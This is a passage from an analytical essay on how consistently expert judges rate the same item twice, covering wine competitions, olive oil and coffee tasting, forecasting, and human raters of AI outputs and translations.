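| Juries that scored it higher the second time | 13 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Smallest and largest change | −8.4 to +14.4 | −4.4 to +9.8 |
| Standard deviation of the changes | 5.4 | 4.1 |

The average rise was statistically significant in both years. A wine needed 81 points for a silver medal, and moving this wine from first to second-to-last in the tasting order multiplied its chances of an award by 1.9 in 2012 and 1.4 in 2013.

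An organiser could subtract the average rise from the later scores, but most of the inconsistency would remain because the juries' changes varied so much around that average. In each year, the average rise accounts for only about a quarter of the mean squared change. Some juries lowered their scores while others raised them by 10 points or more. Individual judges probably varied even more, since averaging the scores of four to six people cancels some of their noise.

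Some of that remaining variation may be systematic. Each jury tasted different wines between the two glasses, so one may have tasted the second glass after a superb wine and another after a faulty one. The researchers would have had to control which wine came just before the second glass to test whether it affected the score.

The juries gave the wine the same award both times in 47% of cases in 2012 and 37% in 2013. The researchers point out that this is better than the State Fair result, where 10% of judges stayed within one medal group. But a jury only had to be consistent on one pair of glasses, while Hodgson's judges had to be consistent on four triplicates.

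### Changing standards

The researchers in Lyon suspected that judges score cautiously at the start, before they know how good the other wines will be. If so, their use of the scale drifts even though what they taste does not change.

Judges' standards can drift during a contest even when there is nothing to taste. *Save the last dance for me* (2005) reports that ratings rose with position in the Eurovision Song Contest and in World and European figure skating championships. A tired palate cannot fully explain this kind of rise, and neither can failing memory, because ratings rose even when judges scored each performance immediately. To isolate the drift in tasters, an organiser could ask them to score the same kind of written wine description early and late in the session. If those scores rose, the tasters' standards would have changed.

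The Lyon study offers weak evidence that warming up helps judges settle on a standard. In 2012 the judges tasted one practice wine beforehand, and in 2013 they tasted three of different quality, which the organisers discussed and scored publicly. The researchers thought this change might explain the smaller rise in 2013. But the two rises differ by only 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

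Judges may also adjust their standard from one wine to the next. Bodington cites anecdotal reports of judges who score the first wine and then score the others relative to it, and suggests that some may instead compare each wine with their combined impression of the most recent ones. A wine's score would then depend on the wines tasted before it, and a judge's preferences could even form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Nobody seems to have tested how common this is.

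Bodington also describes a better documented habit, in which judges seem to decide on a medal category first and then pick a number to match. In 8,400 ratings on the scale of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, unusually many scores fell just below the medal thresholds. When judges score this way, a slight change of opinion may leave the score unchanged or move it by several points.

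### Fatigue is mostly an assumption

Almost everyone who organises tastings believes that judges get tired, and they limit the number of samples accordingly. Their limits vary enormously:

| Setting | Limit or usual number |
|---|---|
| Bread panel | 2 to 3 per session |
| Australian Wine Research Institute's advice | 6 to 7 wines per session |
| International Wine and Spirits Competition | about 65 wines per day |
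| Decanter World Wine Awards | 85 wines per day on average |

*Optimization of durum wheat bread enriched with bran* says that tasting more than three samples together may tire judges and make their ratings unreliable, but the study did not test this. The institute's figure comes from AWRI's *Practical sensory evaluation considerations*, which presents it as general advice. *Factors explaining differences in wine experts' ratings* (Livat, Remaud and Fernández-Olmos, 2024) gives the figure of 65 wines and says it is meant to avoid palate fatigue, but the study does not measure fatigue. Guibert's *What is the limit...?* explains Decanter's limit and adds that very tannic wines make fatigue worse.

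If judges tire, their scores should become more erratic, and a change in the average score cannot show that. The best test would be to serve blind replicates in the morning and again in the afternoon, with some judges resting in between, and compare how far apart each judge's scores are. None of the studies above did this.

The limited evidence on shorter sessions does not show much fatigue. If tired judges score more randomly, they should disagree with each other more as a flight goes on, but Wolfe and Wolfe found a correlation of only 0.08 between a beer's position and the range of its scores. Their flights had at most 13 beers, so the study could not detect exhaustion after 60. A panel that took a smell test four times in a row, with 48 jars in all, told the odours apart 52%, 58%, 50% and 50% of the time. The researchers thought that clearing one substance before sensing the next was a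 bigger problem than fatigue, especially in tasting.

Alcohol could also explain a decline late in the day. Guibert says tasting and spitting about 20 wines is equivalent to drinking a 125 ml glass. By that rule, a judge who tastes 85 wines absorbs the equivalent of just over four glasses. An afternoon decline could come from alcohol, boredom or built-up tannin, and each would need a different remedy.

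### What judges expect to taste

Expectations can change an expert's score even when the wine is the same. Researchers usually test this by serving one wine under different labels. In an experiment by Robert Ashton that Bodington describes, judges gave New Jersey wines higher ratings when told they came from California, and California wines lower ratings when told they came from New Jersey.

A change of score does not always mean the taste seemed different, though. In *Hedonic contrast under misleading labels* (2026), people rated the pleasantness of foods before and after tasting them. In one part of the study, ratings dropped by 4.2 points when the label was misleading but by only 0.5 when it was accurate. Most of that gap came from what people expected beforehand. After tasting, the average ratings were 2.5 with the misleading label and 3.0 with the accurate one.

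A judge could score blind replicates differently if their expectations change during the flight. After rejecting six wines in a row, a judge may expect the seventh to be poor, or may feel that a medal is overdue. Labels cannot explain the difference, because every glass comes with the same information.

### What one bottle and one flight rule out

The State Fair poured all three glasses from one bottle within one flight, which rules out some explanations for the differences between their scores but doesn't let us tell the others apart.

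| Possible cause | Could it make the three scores differ? |
|---|---|
| Differences between bottles | No |
| Printed information about the wine | No, it is the same for each glass |
| The judge's health or mood that day | Only if it changed during the flight |
| The room and the other judges | Only if they changed during the flight |
| Adaptation and carry-over | Yes |
| Contrast with the previous wine | Yes |
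| Position and changing standards | Yes |
| Fatigue | Yes, within the flight |
| Air and temperature | Yes, if some glasses stood longer |
| Unexplained variation | Yes |

Some causes that the State Fair design excludes could matter a great deal elsewhere. Bodington cites an experiment in which coloured lighting and music changed the ratings of more than 3,000 novice tasters. Livat and colleagues analysed 18,224 scores and found that judges were more generous when their team included a Master of Wine, the holder of a prestigious trade qualification. They did not compare different teams' scores for the same wine, so the teams may also have received different wines. A judge who tastes a wine again on another day, in another room and with other colleagues may be less consistent than judges were at the State Fair.

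Suppose that judges at the State Fair became steadily more generous, by 3.2 points over a flight of 30 glasses, as much as the Lyon juries did in 2012, and that the replicates came at random positions. This drift would account for only about 7% of the variance in the noise, and removing it would lower the noise from 3.6 to about 3.5 points. To account for half the variance, scores would have to drift by more than 8 points within a flight, on a scale only 20 points long.

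Contrast and carry-over could account for more of the inconsistency, because they can change from one glass to the next. The State Fair's panels could be used to check this if all four judges tasted the glasses in the same order. When a good wine makes the next glass seem worse, several judges should mark that glass down together. If one judge's score falls while another's rises, the cause is more likely specific to each judge. An organiser can reduce the shared effect by giving each judge a different order. Randomising the order once for the whole panel is less useful because, as *Save the last dance for me* points out, randomisation gives every contestant an equal chance of a good position but doesn't make the position matter less.

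## Are other experts more consistent, and does inconsistency disprove expertise?

People who taste olive oil, coffee and vegetables for trade or research also contend with lingering flavours and shifting standards, as wine judges do. Some organisers serve them the same sample twice without telling them. Many of these tasters rate how strong one flavour is, not how good the sample is, and strength may be easier to rate consistently.

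### Olive oil and the strength of one flavour

Since 1991, trained panels have helped decide whether an olive oil qualifies as extra virgin under European rules. Each of the 8 to 12 tasters marks the strength of the oil's fruitiness, and of any defects such as rancidity, on a 10 cm line. The panel's medians determine the grade, so no taster has to give the oil an overall score.

The International Olive Council's *Internal quality control guidelines for sensory analysis laboratories* (2026) tell panel leaders how to check whether tasters agree with themselves. The leader serves six to ten oils twice, in disguise, and calculates a precision number for each taster:

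precision number = Σ(first mark − second mark)² / number of oils served twice

A taster whose number is above 2.0 needs more training. Someone whose two marks differed by 1.4 points on every oil would score 1.96 and just pass.

The difference between two scores has twice the variance of the occasion noise, so a precision number of 2.0 corresponds to occasion noise of 1.0 point, or 10% of the scale. The State Fair judges' noise was 3.6 points, or 18% of their 20-point scale. An olive oil taster whose noise was also 18% of the scale would have a precision number of about 6.5, more than three times the limit of 2.0.

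This compares a measured result with a rule that some olive oil tasters may not meet. Some tasters who exceed the limit will also pass by luck. If errors follow a bell curve, a taster whose noise is 30% above the limit has about a one in four chance of passing a check with six oils.

For *Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels* (2020), Barbieri, Brkić Bubola and colleagues sent three oils twice, under different codes, to panels in six countries. Of the 18 pairs of panel results, 14 were within the Council's limits for panels, and three of the four failures involved the same oil. When the researchers combined the six panels' results, each oil got the same grade both times, but the main defect changed from fusty to rancid for one oil and from brine to winey for another. Barbieri and colleagues think these two oils probably had several defects of similar strength. A panel's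 median hides much of its members' individual noise, so the study doesn't show how consistent each taster was.

Two research panels provide evidence on individual tasters. In *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives*, several people's ratings slightly exceeded the limit, a standard deviation of 1.96, on one or more descriptors, but nobody's were erratic on every descriptor. In a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, but 1.96 is arbitrary as a limit in rating points, and its strictness depends on the length of the scale. In *Sensory variation of landrace peas (Pisum sativum L.)*, the researchers excluded one panellist for poor repeatability. The others repeated their ratings well overall, but poorly for nutty taste in one evaluation and for fermented smell in the other.

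So rating a single attribute does not guarantee consistency. Trained panels also look good partly because their leaders retrain or remove members who perform poorly. Hodgson kept every judge in the data, including the tenth of judges whose scores for the same wine ranged from bronze to gold.

### Coffee tasters score quality and still repeat themselves

Coffee cuppers, who taste coffee professionally, are closer to wine judges because they give each coffee a total score for quality. In *How Do Cuppers Cup?*, Berny and Fernández-Alduenda had eight very experienced cuppers taste 36 experimental hybrids from one farm in Costa Rica, along with three ordinary commercial coffees. The commercial coffees were served twice under different codes, and each cupper tasted the coffees in a different random order. The cuppers' total scores for the repeated coffees showed "high repeatability".

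Berny and Fernández-Alduenda give no figure for this, and three repeated coffees are too few to say much about any one cupper. Still, the result is some evidence that people can score overall quality consistently.

The cuppers disagreed with one another more noticeably. Some gave higher scores across the board, and cupper 3 tended to like the coffees that the others marked down. Cupper 3 gave lower scores when noticing fruit in a coffee, whereas the others gave higher scores when they noticed it. The coffee trade would normally dismiss such a person as badly calibrated. Berny and Fernández-Alduenda argue that the preference isn't wrong, and that a grower might want to know about a buyer who dislikes fruity coffee.

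The International Olive Council takes the opposite view of its tasters. It calculates how far each taster's marks are from the panel's median and from their own earlier marks, and treats a failure on either measure as poor performance. Both positions make sense, because an oil is either rancid or not, while people can reasonably differ over whether fruit improves a coffee.

Coffee research also uses the word "repeatability" to mean agreement between tasters rather than self-consistency. *Tasters’ performance in a coffee quality contest in Brazil* reports that the tasters were reliable, based on a repeatability analysis in which the repetitions were different tasters scoring the same coffee.

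### Forecasters find out whether they were right

Researchers can eventually check a forecast against what happened, which they can't do with a wine rating, so they can work out how much noise reduces forecasters' accuracy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) did this in *Bias, Information, Noise* for the Good Judgment Project, a tournament sponsored by US intelligence in which thousands of people gave probabilities for world events between 2011 and 2015.

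Their model splits a group's errors into three parts. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Missing information is relevant evidence the forecasters didn't use. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that two coins will both land heads, and hears how the first one landed. The forecast should move to 0% after tails or 50% after heads, because the result is relevant information. If the forecaster hears about an unrelated third coin and changes the forecast in the same way, the change is noise.

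The project randomly assigned some people to a short course in probability and some to teams. It also put the best 2% each year, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. The table shows how much more accurate each group was than its comparison group 30 days before the outcome was known. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better. The last column shows the model's estimate for noise as a share of its total for all three parts.

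| Comparison | Brier scores | Share of improvement from less noise |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained and trained | 0.21 and 0.19 | 89% |
| Teams: untrained and trained | 0.18 and 0.16 | 82% |
| Untrained people: alone and in teams | 0.22 and 0.18 | 59% |
| Trained people: alone and in teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 45% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 51% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 and 0.08 | 50% |

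The large share for training is surprising because the course was meant to reduce bias. Satopää and colleagues suspect it worked by helping people turn vague hunches into numbers. They also estimate that removing all noise would cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about half, roughly twice as much as removing all bias or supplying all the missing information.

These figures estimate noise for a whole group, not each person's self-consistency. The model counts anything unrelated to the outcome as noise, including lasting differences between people. A forecaster who always reads too much into the same irrelevant statistic could give the same answer twice and still add to the noise. Overconfidence also counts as noise. In the terms used for wine scores, the model's noise includes severity and taste as well as occasion noise. This helps to explain why taking a simple average of different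 people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, as Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*.

The superforecasters had about a quarter as much noise, measured as variance, as untrained individuals. Some of that gap is expected, because the project chose them for their accuracy and a very noisy forecaster would rarely have qualified. But they still had some noise and were clearly good at forecasting, so some noise doesn't rule out expertise.

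### Ashton's case against wine judges

Robert Ashton, who ran the experiment with New Jersey and California labels, made the best-known argument against wine judges' expertise. *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012) compares them with professionals in other fields on reliability, the correlation between a judge's own repeated scores, and consensus, the correlation between different judges' scores. Wine judges did worse on both, and Ashton concluded that experienced wine judges have little claim to be called experts.

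Correlations from different fields are hard to compare because the experts did different tasks. A professional who rereads a case file sees the same words, but a taster's second glass of the same wine may be warmer and comes after a different wine. The cases may also differ from one another far more than the wines in a flight do.

Consensus is a weaker test of expertise than reliability. It makes sense where there is one right answer, such as tomorrow's weather. But if wine quality is partly a matter of taste, two excellent judges could disagree indefinitely. Cupper 3 would lower any panel's consensus without necessarily being erratic. The case against wine judges therefore depends mostly on reliability.

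### How accurate can an inconsistent judge be?

A judge who gives the same wine 84 and then 92 must be wrong at least once. Gawel and Godden believe that a taster's quality scores start to have value only once the taster can reproduce them, which is close to saying that somebody who can't repeat a verdict can't be accurate.

But inconsistency limits accuracy without removing it. If a judge's errors are random, then

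correlation with true quality ≤ √reliability

If a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.5, their correlation with the wines' true quality can be as high as 0.71. With a reliability of 0.25, it can still be as high as 0.5. The actual correlation may be lower, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

What this means in practice depends on how different the wines are. Take a judge with the State Fair's typical noise of 3.6 points, and two wines that this judge would score differently on average over many tastings. If errors follow a bell curve, a single score for each wine would put them in the right order this often:

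| True difference between the wines | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 58% |
| 2 points | 65% |
| 5 points | 84% |
| 10 points | 97% |

This judge can tell a poor wine from a very good one almost every time, but does little better than chance at picking the better of two wines a point apart. Whether the judge counts as an expert depends on which of these tasks the judge is supposed to do.

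Bodington found that judges' repeat scores for the same wine are generally closer than chance would produce, as did Gawel and Godden. This shows that most judges respond to something in the wine, but not that they respond to quality, because a taster who simply preferred darker reds would also repeat their scores.

It also doesn't show that judges are better than anyone else. The women in the study by Leder and colleagues had no expertise in art, yet their ratings of artworks were fairly stable from one week to the next, so people can be consistent about what they like without training. A fair test would serve the same hidden duplicates to wine judges and ordinary drinkers, and also check whether the judges were better at something with a known answer, such as spotting a deliberately spoiled wine.

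Ashton's conclusion is about experienced judges, and experience may be the wrong thing to look for. Bodington told the trade magazine Meininger's that a lot of experience may not count for much by itself, and that good wine education might count for more. This is a suspicion, not a finding, but if it is right, Ashton's result may reflect how competitions choose their judges more than whether anyone can learn to judge wine.

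### Are the wines too similar?

A defender of wine judges could say that competition wines resemble one another, and that this restricted range lowers the judges' reliability. This is a good objection to comparing correlations across fields.

However, a narrow spread in the wines' true scores can explain only part of the low correlation between tastings. Even if the true scores were spread evenly from 80 to 100, the State Fair's typical judge would have an expected correlation of only about 0.72. A correlation of 0.9 would require the true scores to have a standard deviation of nearly 11 points, which is impossible on a scale from 80 to 100.

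The objection also doesn't apply to the 3.6-point figure. Hodgson got it by comparing glasses of the same wine, so it would not necessarily shrink if the other wines in the flight were more varied. The similarity of the wines makes Ashton's comparison less fair to wine judges, but it doesn't show that their errors are small.

The similarity of the wines doesn't excuse competitions either, because they offer to separate similar wines. A medal group at the State Fair covered about 4 points, barely more than one judge's typical error. Even if the judges are as good as people can be, a single score is too imprecise to reliably place a wine in such a narrow group.

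### One number for several skills

To give a wine an overall score, a judge has to notice what is in the glass, decide how good each part is and weigh the parts against one another. A judge could do the first two perfectly and still score inconsistently because the weights change. Suppose a judge gives a wine 8 out of 10 for fruit and 4 for balance at both tastings, but counts them equally the first time and gives fruit 70% of the weight the second time. The overall score rises from 6.0 to 6.8.

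Gawel and Godden let the Australian tasters weigh the aspects of quality however they liked. Coffee's traditional scoring form has a related problem. In her introduction to the article by Berny and Fernández-Alduenda, Mary Basco of the Specialty Coffee Association notes that the form combines descriptions of a coffee with judgments of its value, although sensory scientists advise keeping the two apart.

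An erratic overall score is therefore poor evidence that a judge has a bad palate. But the results from other tasters don't show that changing weights are the main reason wine judges are inconsistent. Olive oil tasters differ from wine judges in training, selection and what they rate, and the cuppers repeated a total score well. Combining several ratings can even make a score steadier, because independent errors in the parts tend to cancel. To isolate the effect of the weights, an organiser could ask the same judges to rate hidden duplicates for acidity, fruit and overall quality. If the judges repeated their acidity and fruit ratings well but not their overall ratings, the inconsistency would probably come from how they combine the qualities.

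This would also be only a partial defence of competition judges. Competitions hire them to give an overall verdict, and a winery gains little from a judge who perceives a wine's qualities accurately but weighs them differently each time.

### Stable medals at Mundus Vini

Mundus Vini, a large German wine competition, convenes more than 280 judges twice a year, in juries of six or seven. In 2019 its organiser, Christian Wolf, ran two informal comparisons, which Meininger's reported. At the summer tasting, Wolf gave the same wines to contrasting juries, such as older and younger judges, or men and women. The juries' scores were very close, except that older judges were much harsher on wines affected by Brettanomyces, a yeast that can make wine smell of leather or a farmyard.

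The other comparison was a retasting that June, when more than 50 Scandinavian wine professionals in Copenhagen rated about 660 German wines, some of which had won medals at Mundus Vini in the spring. Wolf said the results were nearly the same and that wines with a spring gold won gold again, and credited the scoring system, in which judges take one wine at a time and fill in a detailed sheet before arriving at a score.

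Meininger's belongs to the company that runs Mundus Vini, and the article's writer is a regular judge there who unknowingly took part in the experiment. The writer doesn't report how many medal winners were tasted again or how closely their scores matched, and acknowledges that a much bigger sample is needed. A repeat gold is also weaker evidence of consistency if most wines get gold.

Even a much better study of this kind would not settle whether individual judges are consistent, because medals are based on a jury's average score, which can be much more stable than one judge's scores. If Mundus Vini's judges had the same occasion noise as those at the State Fair, one judge's two scores for a wine would differ by about 4 points on average, but occasion noise alone would make the average scores of two juries of six differ by only about 1.7 points.

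But they would not be perfectly stable. With that much noise, a wine whose true score was 1 point above the gold cutoff would win gold from a jury of six only about three-quarters of the time. If every gold-winning wine did win gold again, then the wines were well above the cutoff, the judges were more consistent than those in California, or very few wines were judged again.

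## How consistent are the people who rate AI outputs?

Testing a rater's self-consistency should be easier than testing a wine judge's, since the organiser only has to show the same text again, but researchers seldom do it. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Among more than 80,000 papers, they found only 56 that reported self-consistency. Many of the others used no raters, but papers that do use them often report how well different raters agree with each other.

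More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation. Fifteen papers gave too little detail to show how long raters waited before repeating their ratings, and in most of the rest, raters repeated them in the same session.

Cost is probably part of the reason, since a developer can get a new person's opinion for the price of a repeat, and that seems more informative. But, as with wine scores, adding people does not separate lasting differences of opinion from occasion noise. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that researchers who leave out self-consistency in effect assume it is perfect.

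### The same two answers, three days later

The most direct evidence on preference labels comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and details of their own lives. For each question, they saw two answers, one written with access to those details and one without. They said which they would rather receive and whether it was much or only slightly better. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

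| First choice | Same side on the repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people had good reason to prefer one answer over the other, because the questions were their own and a language model had picked pairs of answers that differed substantially. They still failed to choose the same answer about a third of the time.

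Not all of those failures were reversals. Participants could also rate the two answers about the same, and a change from "slightly better" to a tie counted as a failure. In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. If the ten raters used ties at the same rate on the repeat, about 14 of the 24 failures were ties and about 10 were reversals. Someone answering at random with that many ties would choose the same side only 41% of the time, so the raters were responding to something in the answers.

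A wine judge could easily be no more consistent. Suppose a judge with the State Fair's typical noise of 3.6 points had to choose twice between the same two wines, with no ties allowed. If the wines were a little over 4 points apart, the judge's two choices would match 68% of the time. This inconsistency also limits how well anyone could predict the judge's next choice.

Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 77%, but the true uncertainty is greater because they came from only ten people. The gap between "much better" and "slightly better" choices is about 15 points, with a standard error of about 11, so it could be chance. It makes sense that people would repeat strong preferences more reliably, but 75 comparisons are weak support for the researchers' decision to test their models only on the "much better" choices.

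### Minutes later, with the answers swapped

Raters looked more consistent when judging how similar two AI responses were. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people from a university community rate pairs of responses from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical). The raters judged overall similarity in one round. A day later, they judged similarity of meaning and of form, such as layout and sentence structure. In each round, every rater saw three pairs a second time, with the left and right responses swapped and at least 12 other pairs in between.

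| Rating | Repeated exactly | Average change | Agreement between raters (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points | 0.37 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points | 0.61 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points | 0.33 |

Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The raters disagreed with each other much more about meaning than about form, but they were about equally consistent with their own earlier ratings on both. This pattern is consistent with lasting differences of opinion, although 24 repeats are too few to measure them well.

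No rating changed by more than one point. The occasion noise, measured as a pooled standard deviation, was 0.3 to 0.4 points, or 8 to 10% of the distance from 1 to 5, compared with 18% of the scale at the State Fair.

That comparison overstates how consistent the raters are. The two rounds took about an hour in total, so raters repeated each judgment within minutes, and some may have remembered their first answer. The scale is also too coarse to register small changes of opinion. The raters were also judging how similar two texts were, which may be easier to repeat than judging which is better.

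### Translators after two months

Machine translation is the closest parallel to a wine competition, because professionals grade the outputs of many systems. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods of grading translations from English into German. In the older method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), specially trained professionals mark each error, classify it by type and rate it as major or minor. A formula then deducts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. In the new method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), bilingual speakers or translators mark errors as major or minor without classifying them by type, then score the passage from 0 to 100.

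Two months later, the same people graded the same documents again, in the same order. The table shows how well their two sets of grades matched, and how well different groups of raters agreed with each other. Kendall's correlation measures whether two sets of grades rank pairs of passages the same way. Pearson's is the ordinary correlation used earlier for wine scores.

| Measure | ESA, same raters | ESA, different raters | MQM, same raters | MQM, different raters |
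|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Pearson | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Marked an error in the same passage | 70% | 67% | 62% | 40% |
| Marked a major error in the same passage | 83% | 85% | 82% | 63% |

These figures are low for people grading an unchanged text. Kocmi and colleagues also checked whether the MQM professionals marked the same words both times. Only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped at all with one they had marked the other time, and 12% overlapped and had the same severity and category. The professionals were much more consistent about whether a passage had an error than about what the error was.

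The correlations are low partly because the passages are alike, as also happens when tasters rate closely matched wines. In one ESA group, raters marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage, so at least 55% of passages had none marked.

The study concludes that ESA is more consistent than MQM. ESA did better on three of the four self-consistency measures in the table, though the difference on major errors is tiny. MQM did better on the fourth, Kendall's correlation.

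More strangely, the ESA raters agreed more closely with another ESA group's scores than with their own. By the rule that limits the correlation between two wine judges, if the group that repeated the task had a reliability of 0.40, the other group would need a reliability of at least 0.58 for their scores to correlate at 0.48. Such a difference in reliability is possible, since the two groups worked quite differently and one marked more than twice as many errors as the other. Or the raters may have taken less care the second time, or changed their standards over two months.

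Despite all this, the two methods ranked the translation systems almost identically. Kocmi and colleagues used an earlier, independent round of MQM grading as the standard. On single passages, the new grades had Kendall correlations of only about 0.19 to 0.25 with that standard. But when systems were compared in pairs, both methods agreed with the standard about which was better in 74 of 78 pairs (94.9%).

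Averaging explains how both can be true. Each system's score was the mean of grades on about 150 passages, which shrinks independent noise about twelvefold. If a rater's noise on one passage were 20 points, the average would be off by only about 1.6. A single grade is therefore nearly useless for judging whether one passage is better than another, but the averages can still show which system is better if the systems differ by more than the remaining noise.

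### How much disagreement between raters is really within them?

Some researchers have measured self-consistency on labelling tasks, in which people sort texts into categories. Labelling differs from rating AI outputs, but the raters and working conditions are often similar. Abercrombie and colleagues recruited online workers for four tasks and had them label the same texts again after two weeks. Sixteen people completed everything.

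| Task | Same person twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Two people disagreed on a label 33.3% of the time, and the same person, labeling on two occasions, disagreed with themselves 25.8% of the time. If the two occasions are otherwise alike, about three-quarters of the disagreement between people would have appeared even if everyone shared the same views. Among the women who rated artworks for Leder and colleagues, by contrast, two-thirds of the apparent disagreement came from steady preferences.

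These figures probably overstate inconsistency on ordinary texts, because the researchers chose texts that earlier raters had disagreed about. But a study that selected its texts differently found a similar ratio. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) had one person assign news articles to topics twice. That person's agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.80 with their own earlier labels and 0.73 with a second person's. If the second person was about as consistent as the first, three-quarters of the disagreement between them was again occasion noise. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) found that raters labeling hate speech agreed with themselves 74.5% of the time over a comparable interval, almost the same as in the four-task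 study.

All sixteen people were inconsistent, not just a few careless workers. Their self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. With 200 labels each, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, so removing the worst rater would hardly help.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use both kinds of agreement to tell subjective texts from ambiguous ones. A text should be subjective if people disagree about it but each stick to their view, and ambiguous if everyone changes their own answers. But when two researchers classified the texts by reading them, they had trouble agreeing with each other, and their classifications did not match the pattern of agreement.

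A rater can be more consistent on one part of a task than on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and named the function of each, three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The divisions repeated fairly well, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the names repeated much less well, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had invented the naming scheme. That was one person, but someone rating AI outputs might also reliably notice a weakness in an answer and still vary in what to call it or how much to deduct. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people divided up the credit in 50 research papers twice, and their rankings repeated better than their exact scores.

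### Contradictions in existing data

Developers already have large collections of ratings in which some raters happened to see the same or nearly the same thing more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two such collections for contradictions. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and rated the responses. In PluriHarms, people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a request.

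Training on preference labels assumes that raters have preferences to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers then change almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues call these answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. They argue that if many labels are non-attitudes, better methods for combining labels address the wrong problem.

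Researchers used software to find pairs of requests with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Neither percentage measures how often raters contradict themselves, because the paired items were similar but not always identical. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical requests but only 65 had identical responses. In most of the other pairs, the rater was scoring different answers to the same question and might reasonably have preferred one. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of requests differed in ways that the researchers thought should affect the score. For example, one request was about how a school records grades, and its partner was about what personal details the school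 keeps. Raters scored the second an average of 23 points higher, and a rater whose two scores differed by that much would count as inconsistent.

The PRISM figure also conflicts with a robustness check in the same paper, where the rate was 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The higher rate fits better with the average gap of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report for the 683 pairs. If the 136 inconsistent pairs averaged about 35 points apart, like the 44 they examined most closely, and all the others were just under 15 points apart, the overall average would still be below 19. But the larger set probably contains even more pairs of different answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lists about 67,000 distinct responses to about 27,000 distinct requests, which means many requests must have received several different responses.

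A 15-point gap is also smaller than it sounds. PRISM's raters moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and never saw a number. If State Fair judges used a 100-point scale and their noise grew in proportion to its length, about 56% of their repeat scores would be at least 15 points apart.

### What the 57% means

The strictest comparison in PRISM is between scores that the same person gave to the same response to the same request from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such pairs that were at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion or inattention, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion.

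One rater scored the same ordinary chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the user's question.

But the 57% is a share of cases that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so it does not mean that 57% of ratings, or even of repeated ratings, are non-attitudes. To estimate that, we would also need the number of identical exchanges that received similar scores, which the paper does not report.

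The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. The researchers classed a pair as a non-attitude largely when they could not think of a preference someone might have about it. They then found that all 18 pairs involving generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, and took this as support for their categories. But they had used the content of the pairs to help assign the categories, so the match is partly a result of their method.

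Another, more ordinary explanation for some of the swings is that people may have scored responses relative to one another. PRISM records which response a person rated highest, so people were often scoring several at once. A plain greeting could get 100 beside two clumsy ones and 50 beside a warmer one, just as a diluted juice seems worse after a good one. The rater would then rank greetings consistently even though the scores varied.

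Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an unstable answer can still be informative. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a model can learn from it. They are concerned about answers that reflect no preference, or that depend on a question's wording instead of its content. Asking a question a second time cannot distinguish a person with no view from one who likes both answers equally, because each will change sides about half the time.

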